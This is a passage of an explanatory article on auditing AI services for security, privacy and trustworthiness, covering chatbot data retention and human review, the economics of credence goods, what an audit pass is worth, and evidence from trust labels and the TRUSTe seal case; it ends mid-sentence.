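# Auditing machine learning systems for security, privacy and trustworthiness

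## What is an audit of a machine learning system, and what can it vouch for?

In an audit of a machine learning system, an auditor systematically checks stated claims about the system against evidence and reports a conclusion. Companies that run such systems make many claims, for instance that they delete messages after a month or that their staff cannot read them. A person typing into a chat window sees only the replies, so cannot check these claims. Auditing comes from finance, where accountants examine a company's books on behalf of people who cannot see them. AI auditing has borrowed much of the vocabulary but few of the tools. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes AI auditing as a new field that lacks the established metrics and procedures of financial auditing.

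The word "system" can mean a model or the service built around it. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the model's outputs on a body of data. During use, the parameters stay fixed while the model takes in text and produces more text. A service such as ChatGPT or Claude includes the model and everything its operator has set up around it, such as the user accounts, the database of old conversations and the staff who can open that database. A user's prompt can change a model only if the operator saves it and includes it in the data for later training.

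Privacy can fail even when the model plays no part. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sort privacy incidents into five types. One is the exposure of whole chats, either through a breached provider or through consent that users never knowingly gave, and they note that the model is not directly involved in this type. An auditor who examined only the model would miss these incidents.

### Claims and how auditors test them

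*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) follows a recent MIT Press book in defining an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to an AI system. In practice, an audit consists of a claim, a criterion, evidence and a conclusion.

When a company promises to delete a chat within 30 days, the promise is the claim, and the criterion is the rule for deciding whether the company has kept it. To apply real policies, an auditor has to settle details such as when the 30 days start and which data are exempt. In Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers personal accounts, the 30 days start when the user deletes a conversation. In Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, they start when the text arrives, for customers whose own software connects to the model through a programming interface (API). OpenAI's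 *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* exempts chats that the company has already stripped of identifying details and detached from the account, as well as anything it must keep for security or legal reasons. An auditor who found such a stripped chat two years later would not have found a breach of the promise as written.

The evidence could include the deletion code, several months of its logs and a search of the databases for a sample of chats that users had deleted. The auditor might then conclude that the company had removed 59 of the 60 sampled chats in time, including from backups.

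Even finding out what a developer claims can take work. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, collected 28 documents that six large US developers had published about their chatbots as of May 2025. OpenAI's practices were spread over six documents, and in nearly every case the subsidiary policies described practices that the main privacy policy left out. Amazon's written policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers had to rely on a notice in the chat window.

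The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) writes in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that an audit can be limited to two questions: whether the system's processes, controls and performance are as claimed, and whether the system suits its purpose. The agency also considers disclosure of scope and method critical, since readers cannot otherwise compare audits.

People often use the word "audit" for exercises that lack one of the four parts, or that lack an outside auditor. In a self-assessment, the company checks itself. It has the best access, but NTIA warns that it may also be more forgiving than an outsider, and it often keeps the results private. Diakopoulos prefers to call the exercise an evaluation or assurance when the team that built a product also checks it. A benchmark evaluation scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, which may not correspond to anything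 the company has promised, and it doesn't cover how the service stores data. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to try to break into its systems. A break-in proves that there is a weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that these testers couldn't get in during the time they had. An assessor issues a certificate when an organisation meets a standard, and the certificate's worth depends on the quality of the assessment. Any of these can serve as evidence in an audit.

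Security, privacy and trustworthiness are too broad to test directly. Security means keeping out people who have no permission to see or alter the system. An auditor can test a claim like "only these twelve engineers can open the conversation database, and every access leaves a log entry", but not "our service is secure". Privacy also covers what people with permission do, including the company itself. A service that keeps out every hacker may still pass every conversation to a contractor, so a good security audit shows little about privacy unless its scope includes data handling, meaning everything that happens to user data from collection to deletion.

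Trustworthiness is the loosest of these terms. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission divided it into seven requirements, which Verma and colleagues list: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. An auditor can measure an error rate on a stated task, which bears on robustness. Societal well-being is harder to audit, and Diakopoulos relays a warning from earlier researchers that some of AI's effects on society cannot be audited at all. An auditor can vouch only for claims narrower than trustworthiness, and readers have to judge how much of it those claims cover.

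### Access and timing

How much an auditor can establish depends on how much access the company gives. With black-box access, which Diakopoulos treats as the minimum, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters and internal activity. Diakopoulos gives the example of auditing a model's guardrails, which are its trained refusals to help with harmful requests. An auditor who has the parameters can retrain the model slightly and check whether it still refuses. Outside-the-box access extends to what surrounds the model, such as training data, the service's source code, logs, documents and staff.

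For data handling, this last kind matters most. Two services could run the same model, with one deleting each prompt after answering and the other keeping it forever. Their replies and parameters could be identical, so an auditor could tell them apart only by examining the logs and storage systems and questioning the people who run them. Verma and colleagues use "auditability" for the conditions that make such checks possible, and they distinguish it from transparency. A company could publish very little and still be auditable if it keeps proper records and opens them to the auditor.

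The timing of an audit also limits what it can vouch for. Auditors may work before a service launches, after an incident, at regular intervals or continuously. An auditor who inspects a chat retention setting on 1 March can vouch for how it was set that day. To say that the company deleted chats on time from January to June, the auditor needs samples from across those months. SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's security and related controls, can cover either a single date or a period.

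### The path of a prompt

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a worrying blood test and attaches the laboratory's letter. The user's browser encrypts the message before sending it. A machine at the edge of the service then decrypts it, because an ordinary model cannot work on encrypted text. That machine may belong to a subcontractor. OpenAI, for example, uses a Cloudflare service to keep this decryption within the region for API requests to its US and European addresses. Anthropic also encrypts the data it stores, which helps protect the data if someone steals a disk but does not stop an operator who holds the keys from reading it.

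The service may now add material to the prompt, such as notes from earlier conversations if the user has turned on a memory feature. The model then processes the whole text. To save work on follow-up questions, OpenAI's API can store encrypted intermediate results on the local machine for up to 24 hours. If the model calls an outside tool, part of the text goes to another company, whose retention rules apply to it.

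OpenAI and Anthropic use automatic classifiers to detect abuse. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs for the API may contain the prompt, the response and the classifiers' verdicts. By default, OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a threat of harm requires it. A flag can greatly extend how long data is kept. If Anthropic's systems flag a personal chat as a violation of its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

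People may read the conversation as well. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may open consumer content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, and improve models unless the user has opted out. The last reason became news in September 2026, when *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the reviewers do not see usernames but can see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal details but acknowledges that it can miss some. When asked where it told users about human readers, OpenAI responded only after publication,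 pointing to a help page.

If the settings allow it, the conversation about the blood test may also go into a training set. When the user deletes the chat, it disappears from view at once and OpenAI schedules it for removal within 30 days, with the exceptions above. The laboratory's letter may remain, because a file saved separately in ChatGPT stays until the user deletes that too. Deleting a chat also does not remove its data from a model that has already been trained. Anthropic tells its users that their data will remain in such models and in training runs already under way.

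### Training, keeping and reading

A company can keep any one of the promises "we do not train on it", "we do not keep it" and "nobody reads it" while doing what the others rule out. Under all of OpenAI's API data arrangements, training is off unless the customer opts in, but retention and human review vary. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse logs. Approved customers can get zero data retention, a promise not to keep prompts or responses once the request is done, but OpenAI still retains for manual review any uploaded image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw this option from a customer for particular models. It may then keep the content in encrypted logs that no person may read unless the law requires it, or, under a separate arrangement for severe risks, keep flagged content and let people review it.

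A promise not to train on users' data is separate from a promise to delete it, as a lawsuit brought by the New York Times showed. In May 2025, a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer and API data, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI told customers that the order did not change its training policies. But until the obligation ended on 26 September 2025, conversations remained stored even for users who had opted out of training and deleted everything.

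The table lists the main terms for four services, as the companies published them between July and December 2026 unless it gives another date. The Gemini entries are based largely on *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), which describes Google's help pages as of 8 November. The 18-month figure comes from King and colleagues.

| Service | Training | Keeping | Reading by people |
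|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | On unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Staff and contractors, for the four reasons above |
| OpenAI API | Off unless the customer opts in | Abuse logs for up to 30 days by default | Varies with the retention arrangement |
| Claude, personal accounts | Depends on the user's setting | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to five years, de-identified, with training on | Closed to staff by default, except for feedback the user shares and enforcement of the usage policy |
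| Gemini, personal accounts, adults | On by default | 18 months by default (May 2025); 72 hours with the activity setting off; up to three years for chats that people have reviewed | A subset of chats |

Some of these entries need qualification. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, the entire conversation becomes available for training. For Claude, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes training as something users choose to allow, whereas King and colleagues class the same arrangement as training by default with an opt-out. An auditor asked to confirm that "users choose" would have to decide whether leaving a setting unchanged counts as choosing.

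Data retention terms can also change quickly. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's reason, given in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question. By default no employee can read the retained text, and when an approved reviewer opens a flagged conversation, the access is recorded in a log that the reviewer cannot alter. Less than three months later, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic announced a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure under the customer's control, and it gave eligible customers zero retention on two of the models until the system was ready. Bonifacic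 (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by 23 November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. An audit report on Anthropic's retention practices dated July 2026 would have been out of date for some of its readers by September.

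## Why would an independent audit give users grounds for trust?

The case for independent audits starts from a gap between what a provider knows about its data handling and what its users can find out. It goes like this:

1. Users cannot observe how a service handles their data, even after years of using it.
2. The provider gains by sounding careful, so its own assurances are weak evidence.
3. Much of the evidence that would settle the matter is confidential or takes an expert to read, so the provider cannot simply publish it.
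4. An independent expert can examine that evidence in confidence and report a conclusion that users can rely on.

Critics mostly attack the step from the auditor's report to the users' reliance on it.

### Quality that users never see

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. A shopper can inspect a shirt before paying, and a diner can judge a meal after eating it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even afterwards. Repairs are the usual example, because a driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, open with the common advice to ask the mechanic for the old part. The old part proves that the mechanic replaced something, and a driver who knows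 what a worn one looks like can also judge whether the repair was necessary.

Users have even less evidence of how their data is handled, because a chatbot's replies look the same whether or not its operator keeps deleted chats. A confirmation of deletion isn't proof, since a company can send one and still hold a copy. Leaks and lawsuits expose some practices, such as the human review of ChatGPT prompts, but they do so late and haphazardly.

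Users care how a company handles their data but can't observe it, much as buyers of fair-trade coffee care how it was produced but can't taste the difference. Bonroy and Constantatos (2007) explain in *On the Use of Labels in Credence Goods Markets* that reputation does little to deter poor quality in such markets, because buyers who never detect it can't punish it, so no seller can build a good name by avoiding it. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim also expect little from warranties, since a user can't claim compensation for a broken promise without knowing that the company broke it.

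Some sellers take advantage of what buyers cannot see. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews field experiments that measured this. In one, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. In another, about 45% of taxi drivers took at least a short detour and 11% overcharged. Dentists and taxi drivers earn money directly from each deception, so these rates don't indicate how many AI companies mishandle data. But they do show that honest and dishonest sellers work in the same markets when customers cannot tell them apart.

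Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a market can keep such sellers honest under certain conditions, one of which is that customers can verify what they received or the law holds sellers liable for inadequate service. Users of an AI service cannot verify for themselves how it handles data, and liability helps only if somebody discovers the breach. An independent audit is meant to provide that verification.

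### The provider's own word

*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) points out that almost every privacy policy opens by calling privacy a top priority, and that many then allow other firms to track visitors. A site that allows no tracking therefore gains little by saying that it cares about privacy. *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (2025) compares the result to a market for lemons, in which buyers cannot recognise quality and so will not pay for it, and good sellers stop providing it. There are exceptions, such as a few search engines that advertise collecting no user data, but their users cannot check this either.

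The model in Bonroy and Constantatos shows that a careless provider can take the whole of such a market, even when every user correctly suspects which provider is careless. Suppose careful data handling is worth $10 a month to each user and costs $4 a month to provide. One of two providers is careful, and every user is 60% sure which one. Choosing that provider over its rival means a 60% chance of being $10 better off and a 40% chance of being $10 worse off, an average gain of $2. Users will therefore pay at most $2 extra for something that costs $4, and the careful provider can't cover its costs. It could if users were at least 70% sure, so even evidence well short of proof could keep it in business.

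### From promises to claims that someone can check

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) made an influential version of this argument for AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report with 59 authors from companies, universities and research institutes. They ask whether someone with sensitive documents to translate can verify what an AI translation service says about privacy. Their answer relies on "verifiable claims", which are statements precise enough to be proved false, and whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence. For example, an auditor can test a company's promise to follow its stated data usage protocols if those protocols are specific. A promise to act in line with society's interests, another of the report's examples, is far harder to test.

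The report recommends borrowing a method from aviation and nuclear safety that breaks a case into claims, arguments and evidence. For example, the claim that a service removes deleted chats within 30 days rests on smaller claims, such as that the deletion program covers every database, that old backups expire, and that nobody copied the chats elsewhere first. The evidence might be logs showing that the program ran every night. The argument connecting those logs to the claim is weak, because the program can run without error every night and still miss a database it was never set up to cover. Laying out the case this way lets an auditor question the reasoning as well as the records.

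The aim is calibrated trust, which means confidence in proportion to the evidence. The report compares this with air travel, where passengers rely on a system of technology, law and inspection and pay little attention to the manufacturer's safety publicity.

Publishing the evidence for a company's claims about data handling would often defeat the purpose, since proving that deleted chats are gone could mean opening the databases that hold everyone else's. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, give private user data as an example of what developers cannot share. Yet developers must both follow good practice and "be seen to follow" it. The paper's solution is to give an auditor access to the restricted information. The auditor then either testifies that the company's claims are true or releases findings in anonymised or aggregated form. For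 this to work, the paper says, people have to trust the auditor, and failing an audit has to have real consequences.

SE-ML's *Have Your Application Audited*, one of 46 recommended practices for teams that build machine learning software, also advises bringing in an external, independent and trustworthy auditor. It suggests sharing the results along with a plan for fixing the problems. Outsiders can later ask whether the company has carried out the plan.

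*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that public disclosure is not enough. It covers the most capable AI systems and the companies that develop them. Many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and outsiders have good reason to doubt companies that are "checking their own homework". Published test results often omit the exact test conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. As in a market for lemons, a careful developer spends more on safety, while a careless one can make similar claims for less. Safety reviewers inside a company may also be pressured to narrow their review or approve a product early to meet a launch date. The proposal treats user data mainly as an information security matter, something that insiders or outsiders might steal, but the auditors would also verify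 the company's own claims.

Cost is another reason to use an auditor. Bonroy and Constantatos give the example of a coffee drinker who wants to know whether the farmers received a fair price. Tracing the money would cost far more than the coffee, but one organisation can do it once for everybody. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) concludes that where buyers cannot observe quality, third-party certification is often the only way to make a market more transparent.

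### What a pass is worth

How much more confident should users be once a provider has passed? Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an answer from three numbers. They are the share of providers that mishandle data (*p*), the share of those that auditors catch (*c*), and the share of honest providers that auditors fail by mistake (*f*). The chance that a provider that passed is mishandling data is then

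*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 providers mishandle data and the other 800 are honest. Auditors wrongly fail 5% of the honest providers, so 760 of them pass. If the auditors catch half of the mishandlers, the other 100 also pass. Mishandlers then make up about 12% of the 860 providers that pass, compared with 20% of all providers before the audit. The table shows how this result changes with the share of mishandlers that auditors catch.

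| Share of mishandlers caught | Mishandlers among the providers that pass | Chance of mishandling after a pass | Chance of mishandling after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 of 780 | about 3% | about 82% |
| 50% | 100 of 860 | about 12% | about 71% |
| 5% | 190 of 950 | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, auditors fail honest and dishonest providers at the same rate, so a pass gives no information about a provider's honesty, even though the certificate would look the same as in the top row. A pass gives users grounds for trust only to the extent that auditors fail dishonest providers more often than honest ones.

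Wrongly failing honest providers affects the meaning of a pass much less. If auditors who catch half of the mishandlers failed 20% of honest providers instead of 5%, the chance of mishandling after a pass would rise only from about 12% to 14%. But a fail would become much harder to interpret, because most of the providers that failed would be honest.

How common mishandling is across the industry also matters. If half of all providers mishandled data and an audit caught half of those, about 34% of the providers that passed would still be mishandling it. That is worse than the 20% that users faced without an audit in the original example.

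A second audit of the same quality would bring the 12% down to about 6% if the two auditors' mistakes were unrelated. But their mistakes will often be related, because auditors who read the same documents and interview the same managers tend to miss the same things, and then the second certificate adds little.

Audits may also reduce the number of mishandlers, which the example has so far treated as fixed. Suppose the risk of failing persuades 100 of the 200 mishandlers to stop. If auditors catch half of the remaining 100, about 5.5% of the providers that pass are still mishandlers. Audits have this effect only if failing has consequences for the provider, as Avin and colleagues require. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly suggests that companies expecting an independent review may invest in stronger protections earlier.

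The hardest number to learn is the share of mishandling providers that auditors catch. If 99% of providers pass, that could mean the industry is honest or that auditors miss nearly all the mishandling. One way to measure the catch rate would be to plant known faults in a test system and count how many the auditors find. Without such tests, readers have to judge an audit by what the auditors examined and how, which is why Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit supports.

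Bonroy and Constantatos add two warnings from their model. First, a good provider may not want an audit even if it is free. While users disagree about which provider is better, each provider can charge more to the users who favor it, and a label that settles the question can start a price war that lowers both firms' profits. A provider without an audit may therefore have nothing to hide. Second, a label that informs people only partly can move every buyer's beliefs closer to the truth and still reduce the better firm's market share, because it also changes how much buyers disagree. The model has only two sellers and assumes that everyone buys from one of them, so it is a poor guide to how often this happens, but it does show that a weak audit is not automatically better than none.

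### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that users have, while trustworthiness is a quality of the provider. An impressive badge on a careless service raises users' trust without making the provider more trustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill built her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC around this distinction. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, she argues that the goal should be to place trust well, not simply to have more of it. By that standard, an audit that leads users to abandon a bad service works as well as one that reassures them about a good service.

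O'Neill also doubts that openness produces trust. She observes that people in Britain reported less trust in institutions during the years when those institutions published more and faced more scrutiny. She blames deception, which transparency does not necessarily reduce even though it removes secrecy. People who know that their words will become public may even "massage the truth". A provider that had to publish an account of its data handling would have a similar reason to write something bland. Her doubts also apply to auditors, since somebody has to check them too, and she thinks the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer.

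O'Neill's historical evidence is weaker than her reasoning. She herself warns that polls measure trust poorly, because people keep using services they say they distrust. The figures suggest that openness did not raise reported trust, but they do not show that it lowered actual trust. In a later lecture, *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), she accepts that consumer rankings can help people to place trust if a representative sample has rated a standardised product. Even such rankings would not be enough for data handling, because raters cannot see how a service handles their data.

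The best reply to O'Neill is that an audit differs from the transparency she criticises. The auditor studies evidence that stays secret, and the public receives a short conclusion instead of a large number of documents. Her own alternative, which she calls intelligent accountability, looks much like a good audit. Institutions would account for their actions to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence, and those people would report an independent judgement.

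Audits can be useful even though the problem of the guardians remains. O'Neill points out that people need trust because no guarantee is complete. In the example above, auditors who missed half of the mishandlers still reduced a user's risk from 20% to 12%. Users need an auditor with less to gain from a false pass than the provider has, and they may not get one if the provider chooses and pays the auditor. O'Neill also says that well-placed trust depends on being able to trace a claim to a particular source and run some checks on it. Users can do that with a report that names the auditor, the dates and the systems examined, but not with a badge.

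### Audits as rituals

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, raised a different worry in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. The book describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, which spread from finance to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power traces it to political demands for accountability and control. He concludes that it is unlikely to bring more transparency or more democracy, according to Bogdanor's summary in *In checking, we trust*.

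Verma and colleagues quote Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable", which shows how an audit turns into a ritual. Organisations learn to produce what auditors can check. A chatbot provider might write a deletion policy, have a manager sign it off every quarter and keep certificates from staff training. The auditor finds every signature in place and passes the provider, although nobody has searched for any deleted chats. The audit has then dropped to the bottom row of the table, even though the paperwork has improved.

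O'Neill found similar effects in British public services. Hospitals had an incentive to favour the procedures that shortened their waiting lists fastest, even where medical priorities differed, and schools had an incentive to choose the exam board with the easier papers. An AI provider judged by how quickly it closes deletion requests could close them all within a day and leave copies of the data in backups that the measure doesn't cover.

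Brundage and colleagues (2026), who support AI auditing, warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" or "compliance theater". They cite the failures at Enron and Wirecard to show the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients for most of their revenue. They add that financial auditing still has an expectations gap, in which the public believes that an audit rules out fraud while auditors see their task as more modest.

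Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* disputes Power's picture of society. Even if Power is right about the trend, his criticism applies to audits that are bad at catching the guilty, and it suggests ways to improve them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends learning from penetration testers, who look for unexpected failures and combine small weaknesses instead of working through a list. An auditor of deletion could open ordinary accounts, delete some chats and then search the databases and backups for the text, and paperwork would not help a provider pass that test. Outside assessors can also find real problems. Government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety issues in some models before release, which the developers then fixed, though those tests covered the models' behaviour, not the companies' handling of data.

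Even a thorough test can reveal little if the provider knows what to expect. For example, a provider that recognises the auditor's accounts can properly delete the chats from those accounts and keep everyone else's. Brundage and colleagues (2026) therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and to protect their criteria from companies that might game them.

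## Do people trust audited systems more, and should they?

In several experiments, people said they would trust an AI system somewhat more once they learned it had a certificate. There is less evidence that certificates change what people do. Some of the best evidence on whether certified systems deserve the extra trust comes from the privacy seals that websites began to display in the late 1990s. Sites with the best-known seal were, on average, less trustworthy than sites without it.

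### Stated trust and willingness to use

A certification label condenses an audit's result into a mark that people can recognise without reading the report. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) studied a real one, the Digital Trust Label from the non-profit Swiss Digital Initiative. They conducted 12 interviews and an online survey of 302 people in Switzerland, representative of the population by age and gender. To earn the label, a company has outside auditors check its service against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

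Each survey participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music preferences, route planning or price comparison). They rated how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then introduced the label and asked for the same ratings for an AI that had received it.

| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Without label | With label | Change |
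|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

Even with the label, people trusted high-stakes AI less than they had trusted low-stakes AI without it. Scharowski and colleagues report effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.51, which they call small to medium. Each is the average change in ratings divided by how much the changes varied from person to person. Dividing instead by how much the original ratings varied gives smaller effects, between about 0.18 and 0.30.

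The survey also had no control group, which is a bigger problem. Everybody rated the AI, read about a label meant to signal trustworthiness, and rated the AI again. Some may have raised their scores because they guessed what the researchers expected. A second group that saw a meaningless label between the two ratings would have shown how much of the increase came from the label's content.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Each product had a green, yellow or red light rating its trustworthiness, or no label. Pfeuffer paired pictures, brands and labels at random, so the look of a product could not explain the results. Trust, acceptance and intention to use rose from red to green, while advertising slogans made no difference. Products without a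 label scored about the same as products with a yellow light, so people seem to assume middling quality when a company discloses nothing.

Other experiments found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but trust increased among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal.

### Actual use

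Saying that one would use a system is different from relying on it. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, measured reliance in an experiment with 181 participants. Each participant rated how well three applicants fitted a job, and for each one then saw a recommendation from an AI system and gave a final rating. The researchers calculated the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moved towards the recommendation:

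weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (recommendation − first rating).

For example, someone who starts at 50, sees a recommendation of 70 and ends at 60 has a weight of 0.5. Participants who heard nothing about checks averaged 0.06, so they almost ignored the AI. Those who heard that an experienced colleague had verified the recommendations averaged 0.33. The difference was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence about audits, because a colleague who checks every answer gives a much more specific assurance than an auditor who examined the system months ago.

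*The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites* (Adam, Lins and colleagues, 2024) tested website certificates in an online experiment with 191 people and a field experiment with 306. A certificate made a site seem more trustworthy only if the site had seemed fairly untrustworthy without it. Above a threshold that Adam and colleagues call the "trust tipping point", the certificate did not raise perceived trustworthiness or make visitors more likely to register. This may help explain why studies of certificates disagree. It also suggests that a well-regarded AI company could gain few users from a certificate, however good the audit.

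Experience with a system can outweigh its certificate. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of the research, describes an experiment in which 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. It reports that participants were slightly less vigilant with certified systems and initially gave them an average trust score of 3.53, compared with 3.19 for uncertified ones. After they had used the system, its reliability mattered most and the certificate had no direct effect on trust. People were more disappointed by an unreliable system if it was certified, and this disappointment lowered their trust. However, certification did help users of unreliable systems follow correct advice more often.

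Chatbot users cannot see how their data is handled, so using the chatbot doesn't show them whether its certificate is deserved. An undeserved certificate could therefore keep its initial effect on trust for as long as no data leaks.

### Can people tell a strict audit from a weak one?

People care who awards a label. The interviewees in Scharowski and colleagues' study wanted auditors with no financial ties to the company, and one suggested a non-governmental organisation. They also wanted to know who had written the criteria and how the auditors had weighed them. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), another interview study of AI labels, one participant said of a label, "if it has a university stamp on it, it seems more trustworthy". OwnYourAI describes interviews in which both experts and lay users wanted frequent verification and real-world testing for high-risk AI.

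These answers are mostly about the auditor's reputation and what people would like an audit to include. There is less reason to think that people can judge a completed audit. Pfeuffer told participants about the seven European criteria for trustworthy AI but not what a product had to do to earn a green light, and no such rule existed. Participants' trust still rose as the colour moved towards green. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants wanted verification of AI systems the most, even though they understood verification seals the least.

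In the Swiss survey, 81% of participants preferred an AI with the label, although only 55% agreed that it addressed their concerns. The interviews suggest that some criteria were hard to understand. Eleven of the 12 interviewees said the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said this of "fair user interaction". Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

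A direct test would describe a thorough audit to one group and a superficial audit to another, and compare how much each group trusted the system. The experiments above did not make that comparison. Outside the laboratory, however, the provider of one weak seal stayed in business for years.

### TRUSTe

TRUSTe certified the privacy practices of websites, including Microsoft's and eBay's. A certified site paid up to $7,999 a year and could display TRUSTe's seal. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, endorsed such private certifiers as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

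Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy. He looked up how about half a million popular websites had done in automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

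Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. A visitor who knew these numbers should have trusted a site less on seeing the seal. The gap remained when Edelman accounted for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

SiteAdvisor arguably did not test what TRUSTe certified. Testers who gave an email address to Maxmoolah.com, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, received 485 messages a week. But the site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so an auditor who compared its conduct with its policy might have been right to pass it. Edelman replies that users treat a seal as a sign of generally good conduct, and that SiteAdvisor measured what users care about. If so, the seal could mislead people even where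 TRUSTe had applied its rules correctly. Edelman also cites an earlier comparison of 200 sites' privacy policies, by Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon, which found that certified sites' policies permitted more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites.

TRUSTe also missed at least one company that broke its own privacy policy. After users complained about Gratis Internet, TRUSTe investigated in 2004 and cleared it. The New York Attorney General later found that Gratis had sold the names, postal addresses, email addresses and phone numbers of 7.2 million users. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints to TRUSTe since January 2003, none of which had led it to require any change from a member. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

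In November 2014, the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications promised on its website, between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had 1,554 certified sites in January 2006. If that number had stayed the same, about 11,000 reviews would have fallen due over the period, so TRUSTe may have missed around a tenth of them, or fewer if its membership grew. Visitors could not tell which seals were out of date. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had wrongly presented itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and its chief executive described the problems as isolated. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, forbids the company to misrepresent its certification process or its corporate status.

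### Adverse selection, and when it reverses

Missed reviews and ignored complaints could explain why a seal carries little information, but not why certified sites would be worse than the rest. Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when those who choose to accept an offer are worse than average in a way the other side can't see. For example, bad drivers may want more car insurance than good drivers.

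A seal can help a dubious website a lot but does little for one that already looks safe. The tipping point in Adam and colleagues' experiments fits this pattern, although they measured how trustworthy a site seemed, which may differ from how it behaved. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of their own practices, so a dubious site could get the seal almost as easily as a good one.

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of Edelman's study by calling its certification process rigorous. It wrote that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. But a certifier can reject many bad applicants and still certify a group that is worse than average if enough bad ones apply.

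For a seal to be good news, as for a pass in the earlier example, trustworthy sites must be more likely to get it than untrustworthy ones. When certification is voluntary, a site has to apply and then pass, so the condition becomes

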